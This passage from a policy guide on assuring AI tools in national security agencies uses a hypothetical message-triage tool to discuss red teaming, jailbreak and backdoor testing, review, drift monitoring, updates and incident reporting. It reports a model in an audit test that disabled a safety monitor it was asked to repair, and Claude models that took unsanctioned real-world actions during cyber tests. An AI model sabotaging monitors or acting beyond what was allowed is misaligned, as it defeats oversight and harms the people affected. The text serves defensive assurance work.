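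Audits that look for such behaviour catch the obvious cases. In January 2026 Anthropic tested its auditing methods on models it had trained to sabotage the company. One model, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, disabled the monitor's detection functions instead. Anthropic says the main limitation of the work is its focus on overt sabotage, and an agency should expect a capable opponent to be more subtle.

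### Red teaming the triage tool

In red teaming, people use these methods together to try to make the system fail. They start with a threat model, which specifies who might attack, what they want and what access they have. For the triage tool, the agency might choose a sender who only suspects that software reads his messages, a hostile service that has bought the same foundation model to practise attacks on, and an employee of the subcontractor who can change the weights. Each attacker needs a different test, because a team that only types messages into the finished tool can imitate the sender but learns almost nothing about what the employee could do.

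One specialist may not have all the skills the team needs. The agency would want a language model engineer who knows how to tamper with a weights file, a linguist who knows the slang a smuggler would use to hide a meeting place, a network security tester, and an analyst who can judge which failures matter. Automated tools can try many more variations of an attack, but a person should review what they find.

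Testers often remove a model's safeguards to learn what it can do, so containment is essential. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was then its standard practice in such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which an evaluation partner told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four. An agency should therefore check from outside the test environment that the internet connection is closed.

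The agency should also decide in advance when the team will stop. If the team stops when the money runs out, or after the first week without a new failure, nobody can tell how thorough the search was. A better rule uses an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing. The chance that the next attack will reveal a new kind of failure is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of attacks so far. If 400 attacks have revealed 12 kinds of failure, four of them seen only once, that chance is about 4 ÷ 400, or 1%. The agency might require it to fall below 0.5% for each attacker in the threat model before the team stops. The estimate assumes that the team keeps working in the same way, so it can quickly prove wrong if a new tester tries a different approach.

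A test that finds no successful attack is evidence only about the version tested, the attackers who tested it and the amount of effort they made. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that expert red teamers had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype set of filters without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. If successes occur at random, finding none in 3,000 hours gives 95% confidence that similar testers would succeed less than once per 1,000 hours. A hostile intelligence service with 20 full-time staff could spend 32,000 hours in a year. If it succeeded at a rate of once per 10,000 hours, which is consistent with Anthropic's result, it would expect to find about three universal jailbreaks in that time.

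The red team's report on the triage tool should therefore state how many hours the team spent, what access it had, which kinds of attack it tried and what it found.

### What section 1512 and British guidance require

American law now requires the Pentagon to have a policy on these threats. Section 1512 of the fiscal 2026 defence act gave the defence secretary 180 days from 18 December 2025, or until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for AI across the department. As AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) sets out, the policy must cover the following threats:

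- **Model serialization attacks:** malicious code in a model file, which runs when someone opens it.
- **Model tampering and supply chain attacks:** changes to a model, or to the parts and services behind it.
- **Data leakage and model extraction:** loss of information through a system, or theft of the model itself.
- **Prompt injection and jailbreaks:** hostile instructions, and inputs that defeat a model's safeguards.

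The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and for training staff. A report to Congress on the department's current practices, including its use of unauthorised AI software, was due by 31 August 2026.

The Congressional Research Service lists data poisoning among the threats that section 1512 covers, but the section doesn't name it. The section's list of threats is not exhaustive, and "supply chain attacks" could include poisoned data, so the Pentagon can cover data poisoning if it chooses. Section 1512 sets no test that a model must pass, but other parts of the act provide some of the means for testing. Section 1534 creates a task force to build isolated environments for AI experiments, and section 1507 stops the secretary from eliminating certain red teams without a certification to Congress. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance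 on defending AI against theft and sabotage by hostile states.

Britain relies more on voluntary guidance. The government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 principles, covering design through to the disposal of data and models. Under the code, developers should test a model's security before releasing it, and the organisation that operates the system should test it again before deployment, with the developer's help. The code also recommends independent testers with skills relevant to AI. An agency buying the triage tool could turn these expectations into contract terms that oblige the subcontractor to supply the weights and clean comparison versions the agency's testers need.

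## Reviewing the evidence and deciding whether to deploy

Once the red team's report has been added to the test results, provenance record and legal analysis in the triage tool's file, someone has to judge whether the file is good enough. Powell and Oswald treat this as a separate stage from compiling the case. The judgement depends on how well reviewers can recognise weak evidence and how much risk the agency has decided to accept.

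### How the review works

People who compile a case usually want it to succeed, because the project team may have spent a year on the triage tool and the suppliers want the contract. Powell and Oswald's card therefore names the people who fill it in and the people who assess it, and keeps the two roles apart. Separating the roles within one agency is only a partial safeguard, because a reviewer whose promotion depends on the project's manager will hesitate to fail the project. Reviewers should report to someone outside the project. Powell and Oswald also suggest secondments from industry, although no secondee should review a product from their own employer or a competitor.

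For the triage tool, the review could have five steps:

1. A reviewer checks the file against the requirements and returns it if anything is missing without an explanation.
2. An engineer, a lawyer, an ethics specialist and a working analyst each write down their conclusions before they meet, so that the most senior speaker doesn't sway the rest.
3. One reviewer argues against approval, and the compilers answer in writing.
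4. The reviewers write a statement of the residual risk and record any disagreement.
5. A named official accepts, restricts or refuses the use, and gives reasons.

A police lawyer proposed to Powell and Oswald a similar arrangement, in which a board of specialists advises one senior responsible officer. GCHQ's technical and policy reviews examine some of the same issues, and in the armed forces the JSP 936 risk rating determines how senior the approver must be. The analyst is included because people close to the work notice different things. An engineer might count ten missed messages as ordinary errors, while an analyst might see that all ten came from one smuggling network.

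When evidence is missing, the reviewers can send someone to get it, narrow the claim to what the rest of the file supports, or list the gap as a risk that the official must accept. They shouldn't assume that the missing result would have been favourable.

The agency should set its red lines before it reviews the supplier's evidence, because a team that has already spent the money will find reasons to relax them. Powell and Oswald ask, for example, whether a supplier's failure to disclose where its training data came from should count as a red flag. The answer can depend on how the system will be used. An agency might accept this omission for a tool that summarises published news, but not for one that selects which warnings analysts read.

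Some limits depend on values as much as expertise, such as how much more often the tool may wrongly select one language group's messages than another's. The agency can't show the public its file, but it could describe an invented triage tool to a panel of members of the public and use their views when it sets the limit. People interviewed for the CETaS study liked the idea of involving the public but warned against consultations that change nothing.

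### Stating the residual risk

The statement of residual risk should use the units of the job, such as missed messages per day, because an official can't tell from a red, amber or green mark what she is accepting. For the triage tool, the statement could be that each day it probably misses five to eight of the 150 important messages that keyword searches find, and anywhere from none to all of the other 50, which haven't been tested. The official can then see that those 50 matter far more than the margin of error on the tested messages.

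The statement should also list the safeguards it relies on. If it relies on the 40 analysts reading 2,000 messages a day, it is wrong on a day when ten of them are ill. It should specify who bears each risk, whether the public or the people whose messages analysts open.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British safety engineers often ask whether a residual risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under this standard, an organisation must keep reducing a risk until the money, time or trouble required by the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

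Suppose that running every message through the triage tool twice would cost £150,000 a year and recover two important messages a day that it would otherwise miss. The agency would have to do this, because each recovered message would cost about £205. It could reasonably decline to hire 40 more analysts to check the rankings by hand if that cost £2.4 million a year and recovered one message a month, or £200,000 a message.

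ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) is attractive here because it makes the agency explain why it did not reduce risk further, whereas a fixed pass mark would let the agency stop as soon as the system passed. People in aviation and other safety-critical industries also already know how to use it. In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and colleagues recommended it for AI whose behaviour is hard to predict, with a greater duty of care for higher-stakes decisions.

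Powell and Oswald think ALARP (reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable") may be too simple for supplied AI in national security, given the range of evidence on their card and the legal tests of necessity and proportionality. They don't develop the point, but the triage tool illustrates it. Suppose the agency hired 20 more analysts, read 3,000 messages a day instead of 2,000, and found 194 important ones instead of 190. If £1.2 million a year is a fair price for four more important messages a day, ALARP favours the change. But analysts would also open 996 more irrelevant private messages each day, or 249 for each extra important one. At present they open fewer than ten irrelevant messages for each important one. A measure that lowers one risk can increase the intrusion on people who have done nothing wrong, and a comparison of cost with risk reduction can easily omit that intrusion.

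ALARP also assumes the activity will go ahead, whereas necessity requires the agency to show that it needs the tool at all. And an agency can't keep breaching a warrant because the repair is expensive. It makes sense for lawyers to settle what the agency may do first, and for engineers then to apply ALARP to the hazards that remain, such as outages, missed messages and stolen weights.

### Who should do the assessing

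Karner and colleagues compared several arrangements. The table gives the main points for four of them.

| Who assesses | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own staff | They know the use, build up expertise and can work quickly once established | Costly to set up, and knowledge may stay in one team |
| A public laboratory | Specialists are ready, and can do most of the testing for several bodies | Queues form if demand exceeds capacity |
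| Commercial assessors | Available now, with varied methods, and industry pays to train and keep the staff | Buyers can't easily tell who is good, and their own staff learn less |
| A mix | Keeps competition and fills gaps in skills | Practitioners may not trust the outsiders |

In one version of the mix, government sets the criteria and thresholds, contractors and other outside firms test against them, and government validates the results. An official described this to Karner and colleagues as an ambition for defence. Validation can take much less work than repeating every test. Suppose the triage tool's suppliers report 10,000 test results and misreport 1% of them. If the agency reruns 300 tests at random, it has about a 95% chance of catching at least one misreported result. But rerunning tests can't reveal what the criteria left out, so the agency still needs people with the skill to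 write good criteria.

The right arrangement also depends on an organisation's existing experience and resources. British intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when there was hardly an outside market, and had the skills to build their own assurance. They still use external tools only for some specialist tests. Defence has long experience of testing dangerous equipment, but its governance is fragmented because it is so large, and it is short of AI experts and secure computing. Several interviewees called outside help "critical" for defence. The armed forces have a precedent for this, since the company QinetiQ runs tests at 16 Ministry of Defence sites.

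Policing is mostly at an earlier stage, and forces differ in how much risk they will take. They already buy independent testing of facial recognition from the National Physical Laboratory. But police can't describe sensitive work to the whole market, so they tend to return to the same few vetted companies. Some police worry about becoming dependent on these companies for assurance as well as for AI.

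These impressions come from 15 interviews across three sectors, in a study meant to help the assurance market grow. They are a reasonable guide to what practitioners think, but Karner and colleagues did not measure which arrangement catches more faults. A mix of arrangements looks best for the triage tool. Suppliers can test the components and a cleared laboratory can look for backdoors, but the agency should run the tests on real intercepts and make the final judgement itself.

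All these arrangements need people with the same scarce skills. Powell and Oswald's interviewees doubted that ethics boards could review every system. Outside firms also struggle to recruit, and mostly train their own auditors because suitable courses are expensive or impractical. CSIS suggests bringing specialists into the Ministry of Defence for fixed terms and creating a reserve force of AI buyers, modelled on the military's cyber reservists. Until there are more reviewers, an agency has to save them for the systems that could do the most harm.

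### How a buyer can judge an outside assessor

More than 500 companies in Britain sold some form of AI assurance in 2024, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Independent assessors were a fairly small part of that market, and buyers could not easily tell which assessors were good. None of the existing certificates in AI assurance came from a body accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks the competence of organisations that test and certify. The roadmap also cites research suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

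Officials considered three remedies: certifying individual professionals, certifying particular processes such as a bias audit, and accrediting whole firms. The UK government chose to start with individuals. Certifying processes can be slow and expensive, and a comparable scheme for security products took six months to a year on average. Certifying them could also give the false impression that experts agree on methods. Accrediting firms requires technical standards to assess them against, and there were too few. However, a qualified auditor can still do a poor job if the supplier withholds the evidence or the customer allows two days for the work.

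In national security work, an assessor may also need cleared staff and approved premises before it can see the triage tool's requirements, let alone an intercept. A start-up may not survive the wait for clearance, especially if it can expect only a short pilot contract at the end. The bodies that accredit assessors may know too little about defence to judge them.

Assessors may also have conflicts of interest, because many firms sell advice as well as assessment. A firm that helped the subcontractor design its safeguards has a reason to find that they work. One international standard bars certifiers from selling consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management to companies they certify under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work. The rule appears in NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), a form from India's accreditation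 board. That ban doesn't cover red teams or bias auditors, so the agency should put a similar one in its own contract and pay the assessor itself.

CSIS proposes that, once the government's scheme exists, a civilian certificate would qualify an assessor to be considered for defence work, so assessors would not have to prove their general competence twice. The Ministry of Defence already requires many contractors to hold Cyber Essentials, a civilian certificate for basic cyber security. Under the proposal, the Defence AI Centre would add requirements for military operations, law and security, and publish the minimum assurance expected at each JSP 936 risk level. The added requirements would have to be demanding, because a civilian auditor may never have faced a hostile intelligence service.

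### What has happened since the roadmap

Certification of companies has moved fastest. In November 2025 BSI (2025), Britain's national standards body, became the first organisation that UKAS accredited to certify others under ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS has since finished its pilot and opened the scheme to regular applications, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. On 18 August 2026 UKAS gave the training and certification company PECB (2026) its first accreditation for certifying individuals who implement or audit AI management systems. An agency could use these certificates to screen firms and staff, but neither shows that the holder can find a backdoor in a model.

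The planned profession is further off. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* describes a consortium that started preparing for it in June 2026, for an initial year. BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, leads the group, whose members include BSI, UKAS and the National Physical Laboratory. By September the consortium was working on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information assessors need. There was still no agreed skills framework or professional body, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026).

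The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026. In September techUK was still planning to discuss what the fund should prioritise when it opened. Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) records that the National Physical Laboratory received a four-year contract, worth £10.5 million before tax, to run the centre. The two sums probably overlap, because ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the fund. Better measurement could help agencies compare assessors' results, but the centre is new, with its official launch scheduled for 10 November.

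### Rubber stamps, false confidence, delay and reluctance

A review can become a rubber stamp, as Powell and Oswald acknowledge, if the reviewers lack skill or stop paying attention. The agency can test for this by planting errors, such as a result from the wrong version of the tool, in a practice copy of the file. Suppose the reviewers find four of ten planted errors and 12 real ones. If the real errors are about as easy to spot, the reviewers found about 40% of those too, so about 18 remain. Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate, but a team that misses six of them needs more time or different people.

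Even a careful review can leave an official too confident, because she may see a long file and several signatures and forget what nobody tested. Karner and colleagues found that some buyers assume every purchased system has already been through assurance. Before the official signs, reviewers can ask her to write down how many important messages she expects the tool to miss. If her estimate is far too low, they have failed to explain the risk and should try again. Dropping the review would not prevent false confidence, since she would then have to rely on the supplier's demonstration.

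Reviewers should take the harm from delay seriously. Someone told Karner and colleagues that people in defence see assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem". If the triage tool would find 40 more of the important messages each day than keyword searches do, a 30-day review would mean missing 1,200 of them. But if a bad version would find 30 fewer a day than the searches, and nobody would notice for a year, deploying it would mean missing 10,950. With these figures, a review that reliably catches a bad version is worth the wait whenever the chance of getting one is above about 10%. The agency can shorten the wait by starting the legal review while testing continues. In an emergency, an official can approve limited use for a few days, with the full review to follow.

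The last objection is that officials will not want to own a decision about a system nobody fully understands. Karner and colleagues report that a military interviewee was worried because commanders have a process for taking huge risks on the battlefield, but the interviewee did not know how to apply it to models. An official needs to know what each specialist vouches for, what remains unknown and how bad the consequences could be, but she doesn't need to understand every weight in the model. She can limit those consequences even when she can't explain the model, for example by keeping the old searches running. Powell and Oswald want these decisions to become part of senior managers' ordinary responsibility for risk. Sometimes, though, the reluctance is justified, and an official who can't say what she would be accepting should refuse.

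### A decision on the triage tool

Suppose the subcontractor has tuned the tool again, without the 60,000 untraceable messages and with full access logs. The agency has repeated its tests on this version, and the file looks like this:

| Area | Finding | Reviewers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Law | None of 5,000 messages without a warrant reached the model | Pass |
| Six main languages | The tool finds 1,380 of 1,430 important messages that searches also find (96.5%, with a plausible range of 95.4% to 97.3%) | Pass on these messages |
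| Two rare languages | It finds 59 of 70 (84%) | Fail |
| Messages that searches miss | No reliable result | Unknown |
| Ethics | The worst-affected group's unimportant messages reach the top 2,000 at 1.2 times the overall rate | Pass, against a limit of 1.25 |
| Security | 22 of 500 reworded messages drop out, and a scan finds no backdoor | Narrow pass, against a limit of 25 |
| Provenance | The foundation model's developer won't name its data sources | A risk for the official to accept or refuse |

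The official has three choices:

| Decision | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| Approve | Good evidence that the tool also finds enough of the messages that searches miss, with every other requirement met in the languages it will handle |
| Restricted trial | No breach of a red line, known failures that the agency can fence off, and a gap that only limited use can fill |
| Refuse | An unwarranted message reaches the model, testers find a backdoor, or the lawyers can't accept undisclosed data sources |

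Full approval would be premature. The agency has no evidence yet that the tool finds more than the searches do, so the lawyers can't say that its benefits justify letting a model process 100,000 private messages a day. Refusal would be too cautious, because the tool may be good at finding the messages the agency now misses. The official should approve a 30-day trial in the six main languages if the lawyers can accept the developer's silence about its data for that long.

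During the trial, 30 analysts keep using keyword searches and read the 1,500 most promising results each day. The other ten read the 500 messages that the tool ranks highest among those the searches did not select. Analysts still open 2,000 messages a day in total. The agency estimates from past records that the 500 search results that analysts no longer read include about ten important messages a day.

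In these languages, the searches miss about 48 important messages a day. The tool has to find at least 44 of them to meet the 95% requirement overall. If the ten analysts find that many, the official can approve the tool for the six languages, provided nothing else has gone wrong. If they find between 11 and 43, the tool is worth keeping alongside the searches but shouldn't replace them. If they find ten or fewer, the agency was better off without it. The trial's approval expires on day 30 unless the official signs a new one, so that the tool doesn't stay in use just because nobody remembered to switch it off.

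## Monitoring the system and assessing updates

If the 30-day trial goes well and the official approves the triage tool for the six main languages, she should still set an end date for the approval, perhaps a year away. Her evidence covers one version of the tool, used for one purpose, on messages from last season.

### Why approval expires

Drift can happen in two ways. The tool's inputs may change, as when a smuggling network moves from typed messages to voice calls and the tool receives more machine transcripts. Or the same inputs may take on new importance, as when a new conflict makes the name of a small, previously unimportant port matter. The agency could detect the first change in its logs, but it would need an analyst to recognize the second, because the messages themselves look the same. A more capable model may not solve the problem, since CSIS cites research that found a higher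 risk of drift in more advanced models.

Adversaries also adapt. A sender who works out which wording the tool misses will use it again and tell his friends. The tool's average score may hardly change even if one network's messages disappear from the analysts' list.

A new use can make an approval out of date even if nobody changes the software. A manager might start using the scores to choose whom to investigate, which the agency's original rules forbid. No technical check will reveal this, so someone has to ask the analysts every few months what they use the tool for.

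The supplier may update the model, its safeguards or the software around it, and any of these updates can unintentionally change the tool's behaviour. In the agency's last test, the tool missed 50 of 1,430 important messages in the six languages. After an update meant to improve its grasp of slang, it might again miss 50, but 30 of those could be messages that the old version found. If most of the 30 came from one network, the agency could no longer rely on the tool to monitor that network, even though it still found 96.5% of the important messages overall. Testers should therefore compare the two versions' results message by message.

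### What to check, and how often

JSP 936 requires teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", but according to CSIS this requirement has not yet become a concrete contract term. For the triage tool, the agency could record a baseline from its acceptance tests, with separate figures for each language and format, and then run daily and monthly checks.

The daily check uses logs and needs no labels. If messages in one language usually fill 300 of the top 2,000 places and one morning fill only 90, an engineer should find out why. Other useful daily figures are the share of messages that the tool passes to a person, the average message length and how long the tool was out of service.

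Analysts should also be able to report an error with one click. Their reports will cover unimportant messages that the tool ranked high but not important ones that it ranked low, because analysts never see those. Reports may also fall because analysts have stopped bothering to send them, rather than because the tool is making fewer errors.

To measure the tool's miss rate each month, the agency needs a set of important messages that it found without the tool's help. If analysts read only what the tool selects, the only important messages they know of will be ones the tool found, and its miss rate will appear to be zero. The agency should therefore keep the keyword searches running in the background and have analysts read a random sample of the results. About 7.5% of search results are important, so finding 200 important messages a month means reading about 2,700 results, which would take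 one analyst about 53 days at 50 messages a day. The agency should also add to the set any important messages that the searches missed but that came to light later.

### When 17 misses should raise an alarm

Suppose the agency checks where the tool ranked 200 of these messages each month and raises an alarm if 17 or more fell outside the top 2,000. If the tool's true miss rate is *p* and the messages are independent, the chance of an alarm is:

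P(alarm) = 1 − Σ C(200, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to 16

C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* messages from 200. At the 5% miss rate that the agency has accepted, the chance of an alarm is 2.4% each month, or about one false alarm every three and a half years. If the miss rate doubles to 10%, the chance rises to 79.3%. The check would then fail to detect the change in about one month in five, but the chance of it failing two months in a row is only 4.3%.

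A smaller sample saves work but notices much less. The alarm levels in the table keep false alarms fairly rare:

| Messages checked each month | Misses that raise an alarm | False alarms at a 5% miss rate | Alarms at a 10% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17 | 2.4% | 79% |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8% | 55% |
| 50 | 6 | 3.8% | 38% |

Checking 50 messages instead of 200 would save about 40 days of an analyst's work each month. But if the miss rate doubled, the agency would take 2.6 monthly checks on average to notice, compared with 1.3. The tool would miss about ten more important messages a day in the meantime, or nearly 400 over the extra delay. The larger sample is probably worth the labour.

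Even 200 messages a month are too few to detect a small decline quickly. If the miss rate rose from 5% to 7%, the monthly alarm would sound only 24% of the time. The agency can also add up the results of the last six months. An alarm set at 77 misses in those 1,200 messages would detect the same decline about 80% of the time, again with a false alarm rate of about 2%.

An alarm is a reason to investigate, not proof that the tool has got worse. If the tool's miss rate suddenly doubles in about one month out of 24, roughly four in ten alarms will be false. The agency should first label another 200 messages and rerun the original acceptance test. If the tool does worse than before on the old messages from that test, someone has changed the tool. If it does as well as before on those but worse on the new ones, the messages have changed, and returning to an earlier version won't help.

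### Who decides to retrain, and on what data

CSIS warns that deciding case by case when to retrain leads to delay and inconsistency. It wants contracts to fix the triggers in advance: signs of drift, incident reports from users, a significant change in operating conditions, or a change in defence policy. When a trigger occurs, a named person must make and record a decision, which may be to leave the model alone. In the armed forces, this person would be the Responsible AI Senior Officer, who would pass major changes up the JSP 936 approval chain.

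CSIS also wants monitoring, evaluation and retraining to have their own protected budget from the start. Otherwise the work depends on the supplier's goodwill, and a system can get worse without anyone noticing. An agency that spends its whole budget on the licence will find it hard to justify 53 days of checking each month when the tool seems to work.

If the subcontractor retrains the triage tool only on messages that analysts have read, the tool learns mostly from messages it ranked high, and the training set may never include a type of message that it always ranks low. The training set should therefore include messages from the random sample of search results. The people whose messages the agency intercepts also unknowingly write some of the training data. Anyone who suspected this could try to plant examples that create a backdoor, so each retrained version needs another backdoor check.

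### Keeping a way back

The agency should keep the previous version installed, including its software, filters and settings, and practise switching back to it. It could aim to do this within one hour, the limit it set for restoring service after an outage. To reduce the chance of needing to switch back, the agency could have the new version rank live traffic for a week without showing analysts the results, then let five of the 40 analysts use it before the rest do.

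Returning to the old version does not recover the messages that the new one missed. If a faulty version ran for nine days, the agency should run the 900,000 messages from those days through the old version and have analysts read the ones it ranks in each day's top 2,000. The agency can do this only if its legal powers let it keep the messages that long.

Going back to the old version is sometimes the wrong choice, for example when it has a security flaw that the update repaired. The agency would then do better to switch the tool off and use keyword searches until the supplier fixes the new version.

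### Routine and material updates

According to CSIS, the European Defence Agency noted in 2025 that AI models used in defence need updating too often to go through a full qualification cycle each time. If a full review of the triage tool took ten weeks and the supplier released a new version every month, analysts would always be using a version at least two releases old, and the reviewers would never catch up.

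CSIS proposes a faster route for routine updates to defence systems, such as retraining on recent data within the same operational design domain. Material changes, such as a new architecture, a new domain or a different level of risk, would still need the full process. The Defence AI Centre would publish the criteria, and each programme's technical and assurance authority would decide whether an update qualified. The supplier should not make that decision, because it saves time and money whenever an update counts as routine.

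For the triage tool, the agency might sort updates like this. The details are illustrative.

| Update | Class | Tests before analysts use it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch to a software library | Routine | Rerun the acceptance messages, on which every score should be identical, and the 5,000 messages that no warrant covers |
| Retraining on recent messages in the six languages | Routine | The same tests, with newly labelled messages, results by language, reworded messages and a backdoor scan |
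| New filter or hidden instruction to the model | Depends on its effect | As for retraining if few rankings change, otherwise as for a new foundation model |
| New version of the foundation model | Material | Every performance, fairness and attack test, with a new provenance record |
| Addition of the two rare languages | Material | Full tests in those languages, and a shorter check that the other six have not suffered |
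| Ability to search databases | Material | A new legal review and a new red-team exercise |

To measure an update's effect, the agency can run the old and new versions on the same day's 100,000 messages and count how many of the top 2,000 differ. This requires no labelling. If the supplier describes a change as a minor adjustment to a filter but 300 messages drop out of the list, the agency should treat the update as material. A small count doesn't rule out a new backdoor.

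An agency may have to install an urgent security patch before testing it. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, waiting a week for tests could do more harm than an untested patch. The agency can install the patch the same day, watch the daily monitoring figures closely and finish the tests that week.

### When small updates add up

A fast route can let small drops in performance add up over many updates. If the rule allows each version to score up to one percentage point lower than the previous one, twelve monthly updates could take the triage tool from 96.5% to 84.5%. The agency can prevent this by comparing every version with the one the official approved.

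That comparison won't reveal faults that the short tests don't cover. If each routine update had a 3% chance of introducing such a fault, independently of the others, the chance of at least one after 12 updates would be about 31%, and nobody would have fully tested the updated tool. A limit on consecutive routine updates is a sensible precaution. If the agency ran a full retest after every six, the chance of an undiscovered fault would reach about 17% before each retest.

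The agency also doesn't have to accept every update. It could install security patches immediately and combine other changes into one release each quarter, which would leave time for better tests. Analysts would wait longer for improvements, but the delay is usually acceptable if the tool already meets its requirements. If the supplier hosts the model, the agency needs a contract term that lets it refuse or postpone an update.

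### Using an approved tool somewhere else

A second agency may want the triage tool because the first has already approved it. Some of the first agency's evidence is equally valid for the second. If the file hashes match, the provenance record, code inspection and backdoor scan apply to both copies. The second agency can also begin with the red team's list of successful attacks.

The performance results depend on the first agency's circumstances. The system's score of 96.5% applies only if analysts read the top 2,000 messages each day. If the second agency has ten analysts who can read only 500, it needs to know how many important messages reach the top 500, which nobody has measured. The second agency's languages, warrants and definition of an important message may also differ. It should rerun the performance and fairness tests on its own messages and complete its own legal review.

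The same applies when one agency moves the tool to a different kind of text, such as reports from informants. An informant's report is longer than a text message, and its author chose to write to the agency. The model may be identical, but the operational design domain is new, so the change is material.

Agencies that use the same tool should tell each other about its faults. If one agency finds wording that makes the tool rank important messages lower, a sender could use that wording against another agency the next day.

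### Reporting incidents and keeping the evidence

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The draft text, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, defines four kinds of incident. In the triage tool, they might look like this:

- **Unintended harm:** the tool ranks a warning low and an attack follows.
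- **Operation outside approved limits:** it ranks messages that no warrant covers.
- **Materially worse performance:** its miss rate doubles.
- **A near miss:** an analyst happens to find a warning that the tool had ranked 60,000th.

Near misses are worth reporting because they expose the same faults as disasters and usually happen more often. People won't report them if they expect punishment. The draft would protect members of the armed forces, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors at any level who report in good faith. The Pentagon could not take action against a contract based on such a report alone, so suppliers would have less reason to hide their mistakes.

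Investigators also need evidence from the time of the failure. For each message, the agency could log an identifier, the tool's version and settings, the score, the rank and whether an analyst opened the message. At one kilobyte per message, the logs would take up 100 megabytes a day, or about 37 gigabytes a year. The agency should keep them on machines that the suppliers can't alter.

When someone discovers that the tool missed a warning, staff should stop the automatic deletion of related messages and logs before anyone repairs the tool. An engineer can then take the snapshot of the version that missed the warning and change one part at a time to find out whether the transcription, the model or a recent filter was at fault. Finally, staff should search for other messages that the tool missed in the same way. Lawyers should settle in advance whether the agency may keep intercepts past their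 normal deletion date for these investigations, and the contract should require suppliers to preserve their own records.

### The proposals for the 2027 defence act

The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, including the incident programme, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the House bill and the Senate committee's bill. The committee's announcement does not list which House provisions survived. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a pilot of automated tools for managing the security of data in AI systems. It was still a bill on that date, so neither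 the incident programme nor the subcommittee's other AI proposals had become law.

Under the subcommittee's draft, one official would receive the incident reports and sort them by whether they need a department-wide, programme-level or local response. The official would also have a way to obtain logs and model information quickly. For the most serious class, the Pentagon would have to write a corrective plan and confirm that any repairs in it were in place before continuing to use the system. It would have no such duty for an incident confined to one programme, and officials might well classify a failure of the triage tool that way.

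In *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a note for the law firm Wiley, Regelbrugge (2026) calls the programme the first of its kind but finds many of its details vague. For example, the draft requires "prompt" reporting without giving a number of hours. The separate Senate bill that Vincent describes has exact deadlines but covers only large AI contractors.

Another proposal would create a rapid deployment framework that aims to put AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. Officials could reuse earlier security approvals. A register would record each system's versions, performance and security status, which would make it easier to see how far a model differed from the version officials first approved. The framework would cover central platforms that serve several parts of the department, such as GenAI.mil, but not tools built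 for one mission.

The House Armed Services Committee draft requires rapid deployment to still comply with existing rules on testing. However, it requires officials to measure only how long they take to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update systems, and not how many faults users discover afterwards. An office could therefore meet its target every month while the updates it approved were getting worse. The subcommittee also proposed new policies for autonomous weapons and for AI that influences decisions on the use of force. These policies would have to include procedures for fielding a system quickly after a material change and a timetable for re-evaluating systems already approved.

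## Preparing for a supplier that restricts or withdraws its model

An agency that monitors its tool and tests every update can still lose it, because the supplier may object to how the agency uses it or a government may order its removal. Both problems arose in 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over two limits on the use of Claude.

### From a contract clause to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She relied mostly on facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly meaning weapons that choose and attack targets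 without a person's approval.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining limits but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats conflict, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon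 move to another supplier.

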